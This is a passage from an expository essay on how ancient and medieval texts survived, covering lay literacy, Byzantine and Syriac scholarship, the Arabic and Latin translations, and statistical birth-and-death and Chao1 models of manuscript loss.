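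McKitterick has a different objection to crediting the monks. She finds "a strange preference" among scholars for monasteries as the makers and guardians of books, and a reluctance to give the popes and the city of Rome their share of the credit. She argues that book production in Rome must have continued through the seventh and eighth centuries, and notes that popes sent books to Charlemagne and to his father, Pippin. Her evidence shows that Biscop and others got books from a city whose institutions were still working, so the monasteries of the north were not rescuing books from an Italy that had lost all its libraries. Most of that evidence concerns the Bible, theology and church law, so it does not show that Rome was a major source of classical poetry.

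Judging by the dates, monasteries probably would not have recopied so much Latin literature if nobody outside had asked for books. Charlemagne wanted priests who could read the Bible and perform a baptism, and he probably did not set out to save the classics. They benefited because Latin teachers used them and a few people at court loved them. Where that interest was weak, as with Catullus or Tacitus, his programme left a work with only one or two copies, and its survival then depended on an abbey keeping it.

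Monks did not always take care of their books. St Gall owned a luxurious fifth-century Virgil, one of the oldest manuscripts of any Latin author, of which eleven leaves remain. In the thirteenth century someone there erased some of its pages to write out psalms, and in the fifteenth the abbey cut up much of the rest to bind other books. But the palace was a worse place to keep books for long. Charlemagne's library broke up after his death, nobody recorded how, and many of its books ended up in monasteries.

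## Learning kept outside Western monasteries, 500 to 1450

Monasteries kept most of the Latin books that survived the early Middle Ages, but writing and learning also continued outside them. Western landowners, notaries, royal officials and bishops' clerks still needed documents after 500. Schools in the eastern empire went on teaching the Greek classics, and scholars in Syria and Iraq translated Greek science and philosophy into Syriac and Arabic.

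### Who went on writing in the West

Nearly all the surviving written evidence from north of the Alps between the end of the western empire and the twelfth century comes from churches and monasteries, and most of it concerns their property. Historians long believed that clergy and monks did almost all the writing there, while lay people settled their affairs by speech and ceremony. Warren Brown, in *Manuscripts and the Past in Early Medieval Europe*, admits that this view fits the evidence. But a monastery had much less reason to keep a neighbour's title deeds for centuries than its own, so lay documents were less likely to survive.

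Counts of surviving documents can also mislead in the other direction. Brown, Costambeys and colleagues (2012) point out in *Documentary culture and the laity in the early Middle Ages* that many more documents survive from the early Middle Ages than from the Roman Empire. Church archives may explain the difference, so it doesn't show that the Franks wrote more than the Romans.

Italy has the clearest continuity. The Ravenna papyri are Latin legal documents from the mid-fifth century to about 700, in which Goths, Romans, Greeks and Jews buy and sell land or give it to the Church. They survive because the archbishops of Ravenna kept them. Internullo (2024) asks how much such an archive can reveal about peasants, and uses a few plain lists to study the lower levels of society. The deeds show that property owners around Ravenna expected sales to be recorded in writing, but not how many of those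 owners could read the records.

In Spain, people also wrote on slate. Velázquez Soriano (2004), in *Las pizarras visigodas*, edits 163 slates with text. Most come from the countryside around Salamanca and Ávila and date from the sixth and seventh centuries, when Visigothic kings ruled Spain. They include sales, exchanges, sworn statements for court cases, distributions of grain, inventories of animals and clothes, and a list of cheeses. The legal texts follow set formulas that also appear in later collections, so their writers knew the proper forms, though many had a weak grasp of Latin spelling and grammar. Other slates have psalms, an alphabet and school exercises. Velázquez Soriano connects these with rural teaching, perhaps in parish or monastic schools.

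Many other slates carry only strokes in the form of I, V and X, and scholars have long disagreed about their purpose. Some think the slates recorded taxes that local leaders collected for the Visigothic kings, and others think they recorded tolls or grazing fees for livestock. Fernández Cadenas and Sánchez Serrano (2023), who review the debate in *Sobre la posible función de las pizarras ibéricas con signos numéricos*, favour livestock, partly because many of the slates come from places near traditional droving routes. *Pastoralism and Peasant Accounting in Post-Roman Times* adds that peasants could have kept such tallies for their own purposes. Whoever kept them, a person could count cattle this way without being able to read.

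The slates are also a reminder that evidence of writing can be lost. Literary sources barely mention these districts, so if the same people had written on wood or wax, historians might have concluded that nobody there wrote at all. Climate also affects which documents survive. Ghignoli (2023) contrasts the many everyday documents from late Roman and Byzantine Egypt with the very few from the post-Roman West.

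In Gaul, the Merovingian kings, who ruled before Charlemagne's family, issued charters through officials called referendaries, who were usually laymen. Evidence for ordinary people comes mainly from formularies, which are collections of model documents without names or dates. Brown studied a collection of 117 models in a manuscript from around the year 800, probably from Burgundy. Its compiler drew on two earlier collections, one made by a monk called Marculf between 650 and 700 and another from Tours, dating from about 750. More than half of the models involve only lay people, and some still use legal phrases about Roman citizenship.

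The old phrases show where the practice came from, but they also make the models hard to use as evidence. Scribes valued traditional wording, so a model may describe a procedure that had died out long before. Brown therefore looks at what each scribe changed or corrected, since a scribe who updated a text presumably thought it was still relevant.

Pierre Riché and Rosamond McKitterick made much of the case for a wider use of writing. Riché argued in 1962 that the Roman schools of Gaul had closed by about 500, but that aristocratic families in the south kept teaching their sons Latin letters at home well into the seventh century. Bishops and monks meanwhile built a separate religious education. McKitterick's 1989 book on the Carolingians examined the charters of St Gall. According to Brown's summary, she found that the use of documents probably extended deep into the lay population around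 the abbey, and that the habit did not start with the monks.

Bishops' households also kept records. At Freising in Bavaria, a priest named Cozroh copied the cathedral's charters into a book between 824 and about 855, beginning with documents from the 740s. Historians now depend on copies like his because most of the loose originals are gone.

Brown distinguishes using documents from being literate. A farmer could know that he needed a charter, where to get one and how to store it without being able to read it. Opinion has shifted on whether laypeople used documents. Tock, in *Warren Brown, Beyond the Monastery Walls*, a review of Brown's later book on formularies, calls the clergy's monopoly on writing a legend that few people now believe.

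### How far everyday writing declined

Ward-Perkins accepts that people still wrote laws, charters, tax registers and letters, but argues that nearly all other writing disappeared. Pompeii alone has about 11,000 inscriptions, according to *The end of the world as they knew it*, Kingsley's (2005) review of Ward-Perkins's book. In 41 BC, soldiers besieging Perugia even cast lead sling-bullets bearing obscene insults to the enemy's leaders.

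Ward-Perkins compares the writing on surviving Roman and early medieval household objects, because no early medieval town was preserved under volcanic ash as Pompeii was. History of Information's *Evidence of the Decline of Literacy Among the Laity* quotes the passage at length. One Roman fort in Germany has yielded 400 graffiti, mostly initials that soldiers scratched on the bottoms of their pots. Nothing comparable survives from the following centuries. The few names on early medieval objects are so neat that a specialist may have cut them.

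This is good evidence that fewer people had a daily use for writing, but it doesn't show how many could read. A soldier who scratched two initials on a bowl may not have been able to write anything else, and a man living with his family had less need to label his bowls. Mass production also complicates the comparison. Potters at La Graufesenque in southern Gaul, where kilns fired 30,000 pots at a time, often stamped their names on their wares. When such factories closed, a good deal of writing disappeared from people's kitchens, regardless of how many people could read.

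The nearest thing to a literacy rate comes from eighth-century Italy. Ward-Perkins cites a study of almost 1,000 people who witnessed charters. Just under a third signed their own names, and the rest made a mark that the scribe identified as theirs. Of the 633 lay witnesses, 93 signed, or about 15 per cent. Judging from the totals, roughly a third of the clerical witnesses made only a mark.

Witnesses were usually important people in their district, so Ward-Perkins concludes that even basic literacy was very rare among the laity as a whole. The count may miss some people who could read but not write, because medieval teachers taught the two skills separately. It also covers only charters that somebody had a reason to keep. The count is still hard to dismiss, because about six in seven lay witnesses in one of the most Roman parts of the West could not or did not write their own names.

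The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A village can use charters for generations if one person in the district can write them and read them aloud. But this kind of literacy did little to preserve the Latin classics, because a notary could draw up a sale of land without having read Virgil.

Reynolds and Wilson trace the humanist movement partly to a thin but unbroken tradition of lay education in Italy, and to a legal training that gave notaries good Latin and a sense of style. In the second half of the thirteenth century, the Paduan judge Lovato Lovati and his friends were reading Latin poets whom hardly anyone had read for centuries. Lovato worked out the metres of Seneca's tragedies from the plays themselves rather than from the medieval manuals. He seems to have found the text through the abbey of Pomposa, near the mouth of the Po, which owned a copy of the tragedies by 1093.

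### Greek books in Constantinople

The eastern empire went on needing educated officials. In an edict of 360, the emperor Constantius said that administrators should have a liberal education and a good prose style. A good style meant imitating the Athenian writers of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, a fashion called Atticism that lasted until the empire ended in 1453. Reynolds and Wilson think Atticism harmed new writing, but it kept the Athenian classics in the schools, so scribes kept copying them.

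The Church mostly left this syllabus alone, and senior clergymen were among the best Greek scholars of every period. Church authorities burned the works of heretics, but Reynolds and Wilson know of no case in which the Church burned a classical text.

The Greek tradition was nevertheless nearly lost. By the middle of the sixth century, war, earthquakes and imperial orders had left only the schools of Constantinople and Alexandria open. The next three centuries or so left little trace of classical study and very few manuscripts of any kind. Study revived in about 860, when Bardas, who governed alongside the emperor, founded a school in Constantinople under the mathematician Leo. Scholars had old books in capital letters recopied in a new small script, as Charlemagne's scribes had done with Latin. The surviving texts of almost all Greek authors come from one or more of these copies.

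Private scholars preserved much of this learning. Photius, a court official, summarized his reading for his brother before an embassy to the Arabs. The summary has 280 sections, 122 of them on secular books. He was a layman until a week before he became patriarch, the head of the Byzantine church, in 858. Arethas, later an archbishop, bought fine manuscripts and filled their margins with notes. His Plato cost 21 gold pieces, when a junior civil servant earned 72 a year.

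Most of the scribes Arethas hired were monks in monasteries that copied books for paying customers. Monastic libraries were also useful, and Leo had searched them for books as a young man. But the monks were often indifferent to learning. Eustathius, a twelfth-century archbishop and commentator on Homer, complained that most of them cared nothing for it, and told of an abbot who had sold a beautiful volume of Saint Gregory of Nazianzus because his monastery had no use for the book.

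Greek readers lost many texts even though their state survived. Photius discussed thirty-three historians, and the works he read by about twenty of them are now lost. The worst single loss came in 1204, when the army of the Fourth Crusade sacked Constantinople. Before then, Michael Choniates, archbishop of Athens, liked to quote from his copy of Callimachus's *Hecale*, a poem now known only in fragments. No later Byzantine is known to have had more classical poetry than survives today. Reynolds and Wilson consider the sack a greater disaster for literature than the Turkish conquest of 1453, by which time Italian collectors had carried away many of the remaining texts.

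### Triclinius and nine plays by Euripides

The plays of Euripides show the limits of what the schools could preserve. He wrote about eighty, and eighteen survive. Finglass (2020), in *The Textual Transmission of Euripides’ Dramas*, divides these into two groups of nine. One group, the "Selection", includes *Medea* and *Bacchae* and survives in many medieval manuscripts. The other nine are *Cyclops*, *Electra*, *Helen*, *Heracles*, *Heraclidae*, *Ion*, *Suppliant Women* and the two plays about Iphigenia. They survive in one medieval manuscript and in copies made from it.

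The Greek titles of this second group begin with letters close together in the alphabet. Finglass infers that one volume of an alphabetical edition somehow survived when the rest of the set was lost. Ancient readers certainly arranged the plays alphabetically. In *P.Oxy. 2456 and the chronology of Euripides* (2025), Finglass examines a papyrus list that groups them by first letter and orders each group by first performance.

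Demetrius Triclinius, who found the plays, was a schoolmaster at Thessalonica in the early fourteenth century. He had come across an ancient handbook on metre, and he was the first Byzantine scholar to use knowledge of metre to correct classical poetry. He also looked for old manuscripts to compare their readings, and during one search he found a text of the nine plays, which were otherwise almost unknown in Byzantium. He had it copied and then corrected the copy himself.

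Pinakes, a catalogue of Greek manuscripts, lists Triclinius as one of the scribes, along with Nicholas Triclines, who may have been his brother. By 1348 the book belonged to the teacher Simon Atoumanos, and it is now in Florence.

Triclinius's corrections improved the text in some places and damaged it in others. He knew that matching stanzas in a Greek chorus should have the same metre, and he sometimes altered words or added filler to make them match. Modern editors have to work out which changes were his. But without him, about half of the surviving plays of Euripides would probably have been lost.

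Demand from schools cannot explain the rescue of the nine plays. By then, Byzantine pupils normally read only three plays by each tragedian, and there is no evidence that teachers added any of the nine to the syllabus. But Triclinius had been educated in the schools and made his living from them, and he was curious about plays he had no need to teach.

### Qenneshre and the Syriac monasteries

Monks in Syria and Mesopotamia also preserved ancient learning, as the Irish do in Cahill's story. Many Christians there used Syriac, a form of Aramaic. The monks translated Greek works into Syriac, beginning with the Bible and the Church Fathers and going on to Aristotle, medicine and even a Greek grammar. The popular Irish story leaves these monasteries out, although they have a stronger claim to have passed on ancient learning.

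The most important was Qenneshre, on the east bank of the Euphrates. Its founder, John bar Aphtonia, was a miaphysite, a Christian who rejected the emperor's official doctrine about the nature of Christ. In about 530, under government pressure, he led a group of monks there from the Mediterranean coast of Syria. His old monastery seems to have been a centre of Greek studies, and the new one continued the tradition. GEDSH's *Qenneshre, Monastery of Qenneshrin*, an entry in a dictionary of Syriac culture, cites a later Arabic geographer who credited it with some 370 monks. Many of the main translators from Greek into Syriac trained at Qenneshre, and seven patriarchs of its church came from there.

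Besides storing books, the monks of Qenneshre studied Aristotle's logic much as the philosophical school of Alexandria had, and they had some interest in mathematics, particularly astronomy (Watt, 2017). In *Commentary and Translation in Syriac Aristotelian Scholarship*, Watt argues that the early translations belonged to a working school, where students read a Syriac version of Aristotle alongside a commentary, the Greek original, or both.

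Severos Sebokht, an astronomer and bishop associated with the monastery, shows how wide its contacts were. In June 659 he debated theology with rival Christians in Damascus before Muʿawiya, the Muslim ruler, according to GEDSH's *Severos Sebokht*. A letter he wrote in about 662 mentions the numerals now called Arabic. It survives in a single manuscript, as Pearse notes in *Severus Sebokht, “Letter to Basil of Cyprus”*.

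The monks studied a limited range of subjects. Watt finds no sign that Syriac scholars worked on Aristotle's treatises on physics before the Abbasid caliphs came to power in 750. They also did not set out to preserve Greek drama or lyric poetry.

### The Baghdad translations

From about 750 to 1000, scholars in Baghdad and elsewhere under the Abbasids translated a large part of Greek science and philosophy into Arabic. Dimitri Gutas argued in *Greek Thought, Arabic Culture* (1998) that the ruling class as a whole wanted the translations. In his account, caliphs, courtiers, officials and physicians paid for them over many generations because they had uses for astrology, medicine, mathematics and skill in argument. He rejected explanations that credit a few enlightened caliphs or the generosity of Christian scholars.

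Watt (2013), in *The Syriac Aristotle Between Alexandria and Baghdad*, writes that Syriac Christians made most of the Arabic translations of Greek philosophy, some from Greek and some from Syriac. The long study of Aristotle at Qenneshre counts against the view, which Watt describes, that they were merely intermediaries with little interest of their own in the texts. Tannous (2010) stresses that Syriac intellectual life flourished while Greek learning was declining, and he connects the Baghdad translations with that flourishing.

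These accounts explain different parts of the same event. The monasteries had trained people to read difficult Greek and had worked out how to translate it. Patrons in Baghdad then paid for far more translation than the monks had attempted, including the physics works that Qenneshre had apparently left alone.

The best-known translator, Hunain ibn Ishaq (809–873), probably spoke Syriac as his first language and knew Greek, Arabic and Persian. He was translating by seventeen and later founded a school of translators in Baghdad. He searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for manuscripts, many of them damaged. When an existing translation was poor, he compared it with as many Greek copies as he could find and revised it. Reynolds and Wilson rank his scholarship at least as high as that of his contemporaries in Constantinople. Hunain reported that Greek manuscripts could still be found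 all over the Islamic world, and that Greek-speaking communities, perhaps centred on monasteries, had kept up the language.

### Toledo, Sicily and the return to Latin

In the twelfth century, scholars from Latin Europe travelled to find this learning. At Toledo, which Christians had taken from its Muslim rulers in 1085, they translated Arabic versions of Aristotle and commentaries by Muslim philosophers. A large part of Aristotle's work soon circulated in western Europe. In about 1175, Gerard of Cremona translated the *Almagest*, Ptolemy's work on astronomy, from Arabic.

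Gerard apparently did not know that a Latin version already existed. A group of scholars in the Norman kingdom of Sicily, where many people still spoke Greek, had translated Euclid, Proclus and Ptolemy into Latin. One of them, the admiral Eugenius, translated Ptolemy's *Optics* from Arabic. A century later the Flemish friar William of Moerbeke, who lived for a time in Greece and became archbishop of Corinth, translated works by Aristotle, Archimedes and Galen directly from Greek.

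These translators usually worked word for word and sometimes misunderstood technical passages. Latin has no definite article, which made many of Aristotle's abstract expressions impossible to reproduce. From 1266 Moerbeke used the French article *le* in his Latin translations.

A translation is a poor substitute for a poem, but it can preserve a proof or a medical treatment quite well. Reynolds and Wilson give several examples of Greek works that now survive wholly or partly in translation alone:

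| Greek work | Surviving translation |
|---|---|
| Apollonius on conic sections, several books | Arabic |
| Theophrastus's *Meteorology*, one section | Syriac |
| Eusebius's *Chronicle*, one part | Armenian |
| Ptolemy's *Optics* | Latin, made in Sicily from Arabic |
| Some works under Galen's name | Latin, made at Naples from Greek |

### Cities and secluded houses compared

Unlike isolated monasteries, Constantinople and Baghdad had salaried teachers, rich buyers, and enough readers to notice when a copy was faulty. Scholars there could compare manuscripts and add to what they had inherited. The need for officials and doctors also brought new students to the texts in each generation.

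The weakness of these centres of learning was that they mostly kept what was useful. Baghdad's patrons wanted Galen and Aristotle but had little interest in Greek tragedy. Byzantine schools shortened their reading lists, and the survival of works left off them depended on a few enthusiasts. People in Egypt were still reading Sappho in the seventh century, but no medieval manuscript of her poems survives. Capitals also gathered rare books in one place, where a single army could destroy them.

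A secluded monastery could sometimes keep an unwanted book longer, as Lorsch did with its copy of Livy, but the text reached other readers only when a scholar came looking for it.

The monastery of Qenneshre worked much more like a city school. It stood on a riverbank far from the capital and a hostile emperor, but its monks had students, worked in two languages and belonged to a church that needed educated bishops. In about 811, during a rebellion, a band of Arabs plundered and burned the monastery. Around 820 the patriarch Dionysios, who had trained there, got permission to rebuild it, whereas Vivarium had no known graduate who could have done the same.

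## What models of manuscript survival show about refuges

Lorsch kept five books of Livy that survived nowhere else, while the Cluny manuscript of Cicero survived the Middle Ages but was later lost. Cases like these show what could happen to a book, but not how likely it was. To estimate the odds, researchers have borrowed a model from population biology, treating manuscripts as individuals, copying as birth and destruction as death.

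### Copy rate, loss rate and extinction

The simplest model has two rates, which are the same for every manuscript, whatever its age or quality. The copy rate, λ, is the average number of copies scribes make from each manuscript per unit of time. The loss rate, μ, is the chance per unit of time that a manuscript perishes.

If copying stops and manuscripts are lost at a rate μ, each one survives to time t with probability e^(−μt). Half of a large collection is lost after (ln 2)/μ, its half-life. A loss rate of 0.1 per century gives a half-life of about 690 years, and a rate of 1 per century gives about 69 years.

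If λ is greater than μ, the number of manuscripts grows on average, but a text with few copies can still die out through bad luck. Let q be the chance that one manuscript and all its descendants eventually perish. Either the manuscript perishes before anyone copies it, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or a scribe copies it first, with probability λ/(λ + μ). In the second case there are two manuscripts, and both lines must fail, which has probability q². So:

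q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and μ/λ, and the second applies when λ exceeds μ. In that case, a text that starts with M copies has a (μ/λ)^M chance of extinction, because all M lines of descent have to fail. If λ is no greater than μ, the text will certainly die out eventually.

If scribes copy manuscripts twice as fast as the manuscripts perish, a text with one copy has an even chance of extinction, but a text with five copies has only about a 3 per cent chance. A text is therefore most at risk when it is new, or when a disaster has reduced it to one or two copies. Between 550 and 750, scribes hardly copied the Latin classics at all.

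### Bede's textbooks

In 2005 John Cisne, an earth scientist at Cornell University, fitted a model of this kind to four textbooks by Bede. The best known is *The Reckoning of Time* (725), which remained the standard work on arithmetic and the calendar until the sixteenth century. Its first chapter explains how to count on your fingers, so merchants as well as monks read it.

Cisne counted the surviving parchment copies from each century up to 1500 and treated them like fossils of a vanished population. He assumed that the rate of copying fell as the number of manuscripts approached an upper limit, because scribes made expensive books to order and demand would eventually run out. He kept the loss rate constant, reasoning that people mostly destroyed manuscripts by accident.

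| Textbook | λ per century | μ per century | μ/λ | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Reckoning of Time* | 3.6 | 0.11 | 0.032 | about 630 years |
| *On Times* | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.033 | about 870 years |
| *On the Nature of Things* | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.040 | about 690 years |
| *The Art of Metre* | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.070 | about 390 years |

The fitted curves explained 96 to 99 per cent of the variation in the counts. On these figures, one of these manuscripts was about 15 to 30 times more likely to be copied than to be destroyed by accident, and in the early years the number of copies doubled every two or three decades.

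Cisne checked the results against other evidence. A half-life of about six centuries implies that roughly two in seven ninth-century copies still exist, while Bischoff had suggested about one in seven for Carolingian manuscripts in general. Even at Bischoff's lower rate, the chance that at least one of a dozen copies would survive is above 80 per cent. Cisne also applied an extinction risk of 7 per cent to 35 works, mostly non-technical, that Bede listed as his own in 731. He expected two or three of them to be lost, and three have been.

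He concluded that most of the technical works circulating in Latin on parchment in the early Middle Ages probably survive in some form. He thought the great losses of ancient literature came earlier, when copyists changed from papyrus to parchment in the third and fourth centuries.

### Declercq's objections

Declercq replied later the same year that the model seriously underestimated the losses. Cisne's survival rate implied that just under 300 copies of *The Reckoning of Time* existed in the ninth century. But Charlemagne had put the calendar on the curriculum in 789, and his empire's cathedrals and monasteries had about 880 libraries. Declercq raised the total to at least 1,000 by including England and Ireland, and noted that many libraries owned several copies. If there were only 1,000 copies, the same number of surviving copies would be less than 9 per cent.

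Old booklists also suggest heavier losses. Around 1265 the church of St Donatian in Bruges listed 109 books, of which one survives. Egmond abbey in Holland listed 232 around 1400, and 14 survive. Cisne had cited higher survival rates from Bobbio and Exeter, but Declercq considered them unrepresentative. In Britain, scholars can identify more than 6,000 medieval books from some 500 libraries, but nearly half of the books come from 14 libraries. More than 400 of the other libraries have left between one and ten books each.

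Declercq's third objection was that loss rates and demand kept changing. The Caroline minuscule script made older books hard to read, and by the twelfth century many Carolingian textbooks were out of date. These changes would make the number of surviving copies rise steeply in the ninth century and level off later even if Cisne's assumptions were wrong, so a good fit to a curve of that shape is weak evidence for his model.

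The first two objections weaken Cisne's estimate for manuscripts more than his conclusion about texts. If a textbook had 1,000 copies in hundreds of libraries and 99 per cent of the copies perished, about ten would be left. The third objection is more serious because it removes the reason for applying Bede's numbers to other authors. Teachers wanted Bede's textbooks for centuries, but Catullus had hardly any readers, so we cannot assume that scribes copied him at a similar rate.

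### Estimating lost works from surviving ones

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, used a method from ecologists, who never see every species in a forest and have to estimate how many they missed. The method does not need a copy rate or a loss rate. According to Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?*, the idea came up when Folgert Karsdorp compared the loss of literature to the problem of tracking living species.

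In this analogy, each work is a species and each surviving manuscript is a sighting. If many works survive in only one copy, many others probably survive in none. Ecologists use a formula called Chao1, by which the number of missing works is at least about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of works with exactly one copy and f₂ the number with exactly two. For Irish, f₁ is 69 and f₂ is 54, so at least about 44 works are missing. Since 188 survive, the survival rate is at most about 81 per cent.

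The study covers heroic and chivalric stories, such as the romances of King Arthur and the Irish epic *Táin Bó Cuailnge*, in six vernacular languages. It does not cover classical texts or other works in Latin.

| Language | Surviving works | Surviving documents | Collections holding them | Estimated survival of works | Estimated survival of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 449 | 15 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
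| German | 128 | 1,088 | 389 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 295 | 12 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| French | 222 | 1,473 | 234 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 75 | 167 | 80 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 176 | 36 | 38.6% | 4.9% |

Across all six languages, 3,648 of an estimated 40,614 documents survive (9 per cent), as do 799 of some 1,170 works (about 68 per cent). The result for documents is plausible, because book historians had already estimated from library catalogues that about 7 per cent of ordinary manuscripts survive. The true losses may be greater, because Chao1 gives a minimum for what is missing.

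The estimates for single languages are much less certain than the total. The confidence interval for the survival rate of English works runs from about 23 to 57 per cent. The English figure also leaves out stories that people in England wrote in Anglo-Norman, their own variety of French. When Kestemont and colleagues added these, the estimated survival rate rose to 51.6 per cent.

### Evenness and islands

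The six literatures differ in how evenly their copies were spread over their works. Suppose two literatures each have ten works and 100 manuscripts. In the first, every work has ten copies. In the second, one favourite has 91 copies and the other nine works have one each. If each manuscript has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, both literatures will lose 90 manuscripts on average, but the first will keep between six and seven works and the second only about two.

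Ecologists measure evenness on a scale from 0 to 1. One common formula is (D − 1)/(S − 1), where S is the number of works and D is the effective number of works, which gives less weight to rare ones. One way to calculate D is to square each work's share of the manuscripts, add the squares and divide 1 by the sum. The first literature in the example scores 1, and the second about 0.02.

Kestemont and colleagues found that Irish and Icelandic manuscripts were spread unusually evenly across works, and French ones very unevenly. They connect this evenness with islands, where ecologists find fewer species but a more even balance between them. To explore a possible cause, they simulated people copying cultural variants from their neighbours and occasionally inventing new ones. In populations of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, giving each person fewer neighbours to copy from kept any single variant from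 becoming as dominant, so the variants were more evenly distributed.

The evidence for an island effect is suggestive but thin. Kestemont and colleagues did not compare the simulation with the medieval data, because nobody knows how many people read these stories or how those readers were connected. They also acknowledge that small isolated groups are more likely to lose cultural traits by chance. German literature, from the middle of the Continent, has almost the same survival rate as Irish and Icelandic, while English, mainly an island literature, has the lowest.

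Printing may also explain part of the difference. It had little effect on manuscript copying in Ireland and Iceland, where people kept circulating stories in handwritten copies into modern times. Elsewhere, an owner with a printed edition had less reason to keep an old manuscript.

People are most likely to quote the Irish figure of 81 per cent in support of the rescue story, but it concerns stories that the Irish told in their own language. The transmission of these stories was also precarious. Kestemont and colleagues cite Donnchadh Ó Corráin's count of 117 Old and Middle Irish narratives, of which 34 survive in a single manuscript and 31 in only two. All the Irish documents in the study are in 15 collections and the Icelandic ones are in 12, while the German ones are spread across nearly 400.

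### Simulating five centuries of French romances

Chao1 treats a manuscript from 1200 the same as one from 1440. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, returned to the birth-and-death model for French chivalric stories. They simulated 250 years of copying and loss, then 250 years of loss alone to represent the time between the Renaissance, when these stories went out of fashion, and modern efforts to conserve old books. Each step represented three months, roughly the time a scribe needed to copy a book of 200 leaves.

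The study simulated 10,000 texts for each pair of copy and loss rates and compared the results with real manuscripts. The comparison covered how many copies of a text survive, how many years separate the oldest from the youngest, and the shape of the copies' family tree. The best match had a copy rate of about 3.0 to 3.8 per century and a loss rate of about 1.3 to 1.8. The copy rates are close to those Cisne found for Bede, but the loss rates are roughly ten times higher, which gives manuscripts a half-life of only 40 to 60 years.

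With rates in the middle of these ranges, one original produces an average of about 200 manuscripts over 250 years. About 110 of them remain when copying stops, and two or three are left after another 250 years. Camps and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the works survive, but only about 1 per cent of the manuscripts.

These losses are heavier than the ones Kestemont and colleagues estimated for French in 2022. When Camps and colleagues applied Chao1 to their own simulated data, it overestimated survival by a factor of about two. Kestemont and colleagues' figures may not all be too high by that much, because real manuscripts are distributed differently from the simulated ones. Estimates from the birth-and-death model also depend on its details. Camps and Randon-Furling used an earlier version in *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (2022) and put the survival of French epics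 at only 22 per cent.

In 1928 Joseph Bédier noticed that nearly all the family trees of manuscripts in editions of medieval texts split into exactly two branches at the top, and he suspected that editors were causing the pattern. In the simulation, which involves no editors, 60 to 64 per cent of the trees split this way. The figure for real French texts is 77 per cent, so chance may account for most of the pattern.

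Chance alone does not explain everything, however. In the model, every text has the same prospects, and differences between texts come only from luck. Real manuscripts depart from its results in several ways:

- A few real texts survive in far more copies than the model produces.
- The number of surviving manuscripts from each period rises and falls, while in the model it grows steadily.
- Real family trees are more lopsided than simulated ones.

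Camps and colleagues suggest that taste and historical events had some influence, and that writers made new texts by adapting popular old ones. They link the ups and downs to the Black Death, the Hundred Years' War and changes in literary fashion. Micah Hanks, who reported on the study after it appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in July 2026, adds that the plague probably contributed to the destruction of manuscripts. The École nationale des chartes' *LostMa* project is now investigating how far the survival of medieval texts departs from chance, and why.

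### Books for use and books for keeping

A constant loss rate makes it hard to explain why so many old manuscripts survive. *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?*, by Godreau, Moins and colleagues, includes one calculation in which a manuscript from 1450 is 15 times more likely to survive than one from 1300. Yet many French manuscripts survive from around 1300. For that many to survive under this model, scribes would have had to copy most of the manuscripts several times a year.

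Godreau and colleagues divide manuscripts into two kinds. "Diffusion" manuscripts are plain working copies, which scribes often use as exemplars and which soon wear out. "Conservation" manuscripts are finer books that collectors keep on a shelf. They last much longer, but scribes seldom copy them. Each new copy has a fixed chance of becoming a conservation manuscript.

So far the researchers have tested only an extreme case of the model, in which scribes never copy conservation manuscripts and nothing destroys them. This case reproduces the growth of book production in the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries and the crisis of the fourteenth. The researchers do not yet have data on which kind each surviving book is, so they treated them all as conservation manuscripts.

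The distinction comes from French literature, but it is useful for thinking about refuges. Lorsch's Livy resembled a conservation manuscript because it lasted about a thousand years and nobody at Lorsch copied it. A monastery full of such books could preserve texts very well without spreading them. Working copies spread a text, but they are the first to disappear when demand stops.

### Twelve copies in a refuge

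The model can show what a refuge needs to keep a text through a long period without copying. If the period lasts 200 years and the loss rate is 1 per century, a single copy has a chance of e⁻², or about 0.135, of surviving. If there are twelve copies and their losses are independent, the chance that all of them perish is (1 − 0.135)¹², or about 0.175, so the chance that at least one survives is about 0.825.

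The loss rate makes a large difference. The table uses estimates from Cisne and from Camps and colleagues, who also report figures that the historian Eltjo Buringh compiled from medieval library catalogues. Buringh estimated that about 25 per cent of manuscripts perished per century until the twelfth century, rising to as much as 43 per cent in the fifteenth.

| Loss rate per century | Source of the rate | One copy lasts 200 years | At least one of twelve lasts |
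|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Cisne, *The Reckoning of Time* | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
| 0.29 | Buringh, 25% lost per century | 0.56 | over 0.99 |
| 0.56 | Buringh, 43% lost per century | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | Illustration | 0.14 | 0.825 |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | Camps and colleagues, French stories | 0.08 to 0.03 | 0.62 to 0.30 |

The figures for twelve copies are too optimistic for most monasteries, because they are based on each book being lost independently, and a fire can destroy a whole library at once. Suppose all twelve copies are in one building that has an even chance of burning down during the 200 years, in addition to the ordinary losses. The chance that at least one copy survives then falls from 0.825 to about 0.41.

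Extra copies in the same building help very little:

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|
| 12 copies in one building | 0.41 |
| 24 copies in one building | 0.48 |
| Any number of copies in one building | never above 0.50 |
| 12 copies, six in each of two buildings | 0.50 |
| 12 copies, one in each of 12 buildings | 0.57 |
| 24 copies, twelve in each of two buildings | 0.66 |

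If one building holds every copy of a text, the text is no more likely to survive than the building, however many copies there are. Moving six of the copies to a second building helps about as much as adding unlimited copies to the first.

If buildings rarely burn, having more copies can matter more than dividing them between buildings. With a one in ten chance of fire, 24 copies in one building give a survival chance of 0.87, while twelve copies divided between two buildings give only 0.77. Dividing a fixed number of copies still improves the chance, which rises to 0.93 for 24 copies in two buildings.

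Separate buildings only help in this way if no single event destroys them all. Hundreds of English monasteries had protected books from local fires, but they were all under the same king. In the 1530s Henry VIII's government began closing them, and many of their libraries were scattered or destroyed within a few years. Camps and colleagues calculate from Buringh's data that 91 per cent of the catalogued books in England have been lost, compared with 72 per cent in France, where many religious houses kept their collections until the Revolution.

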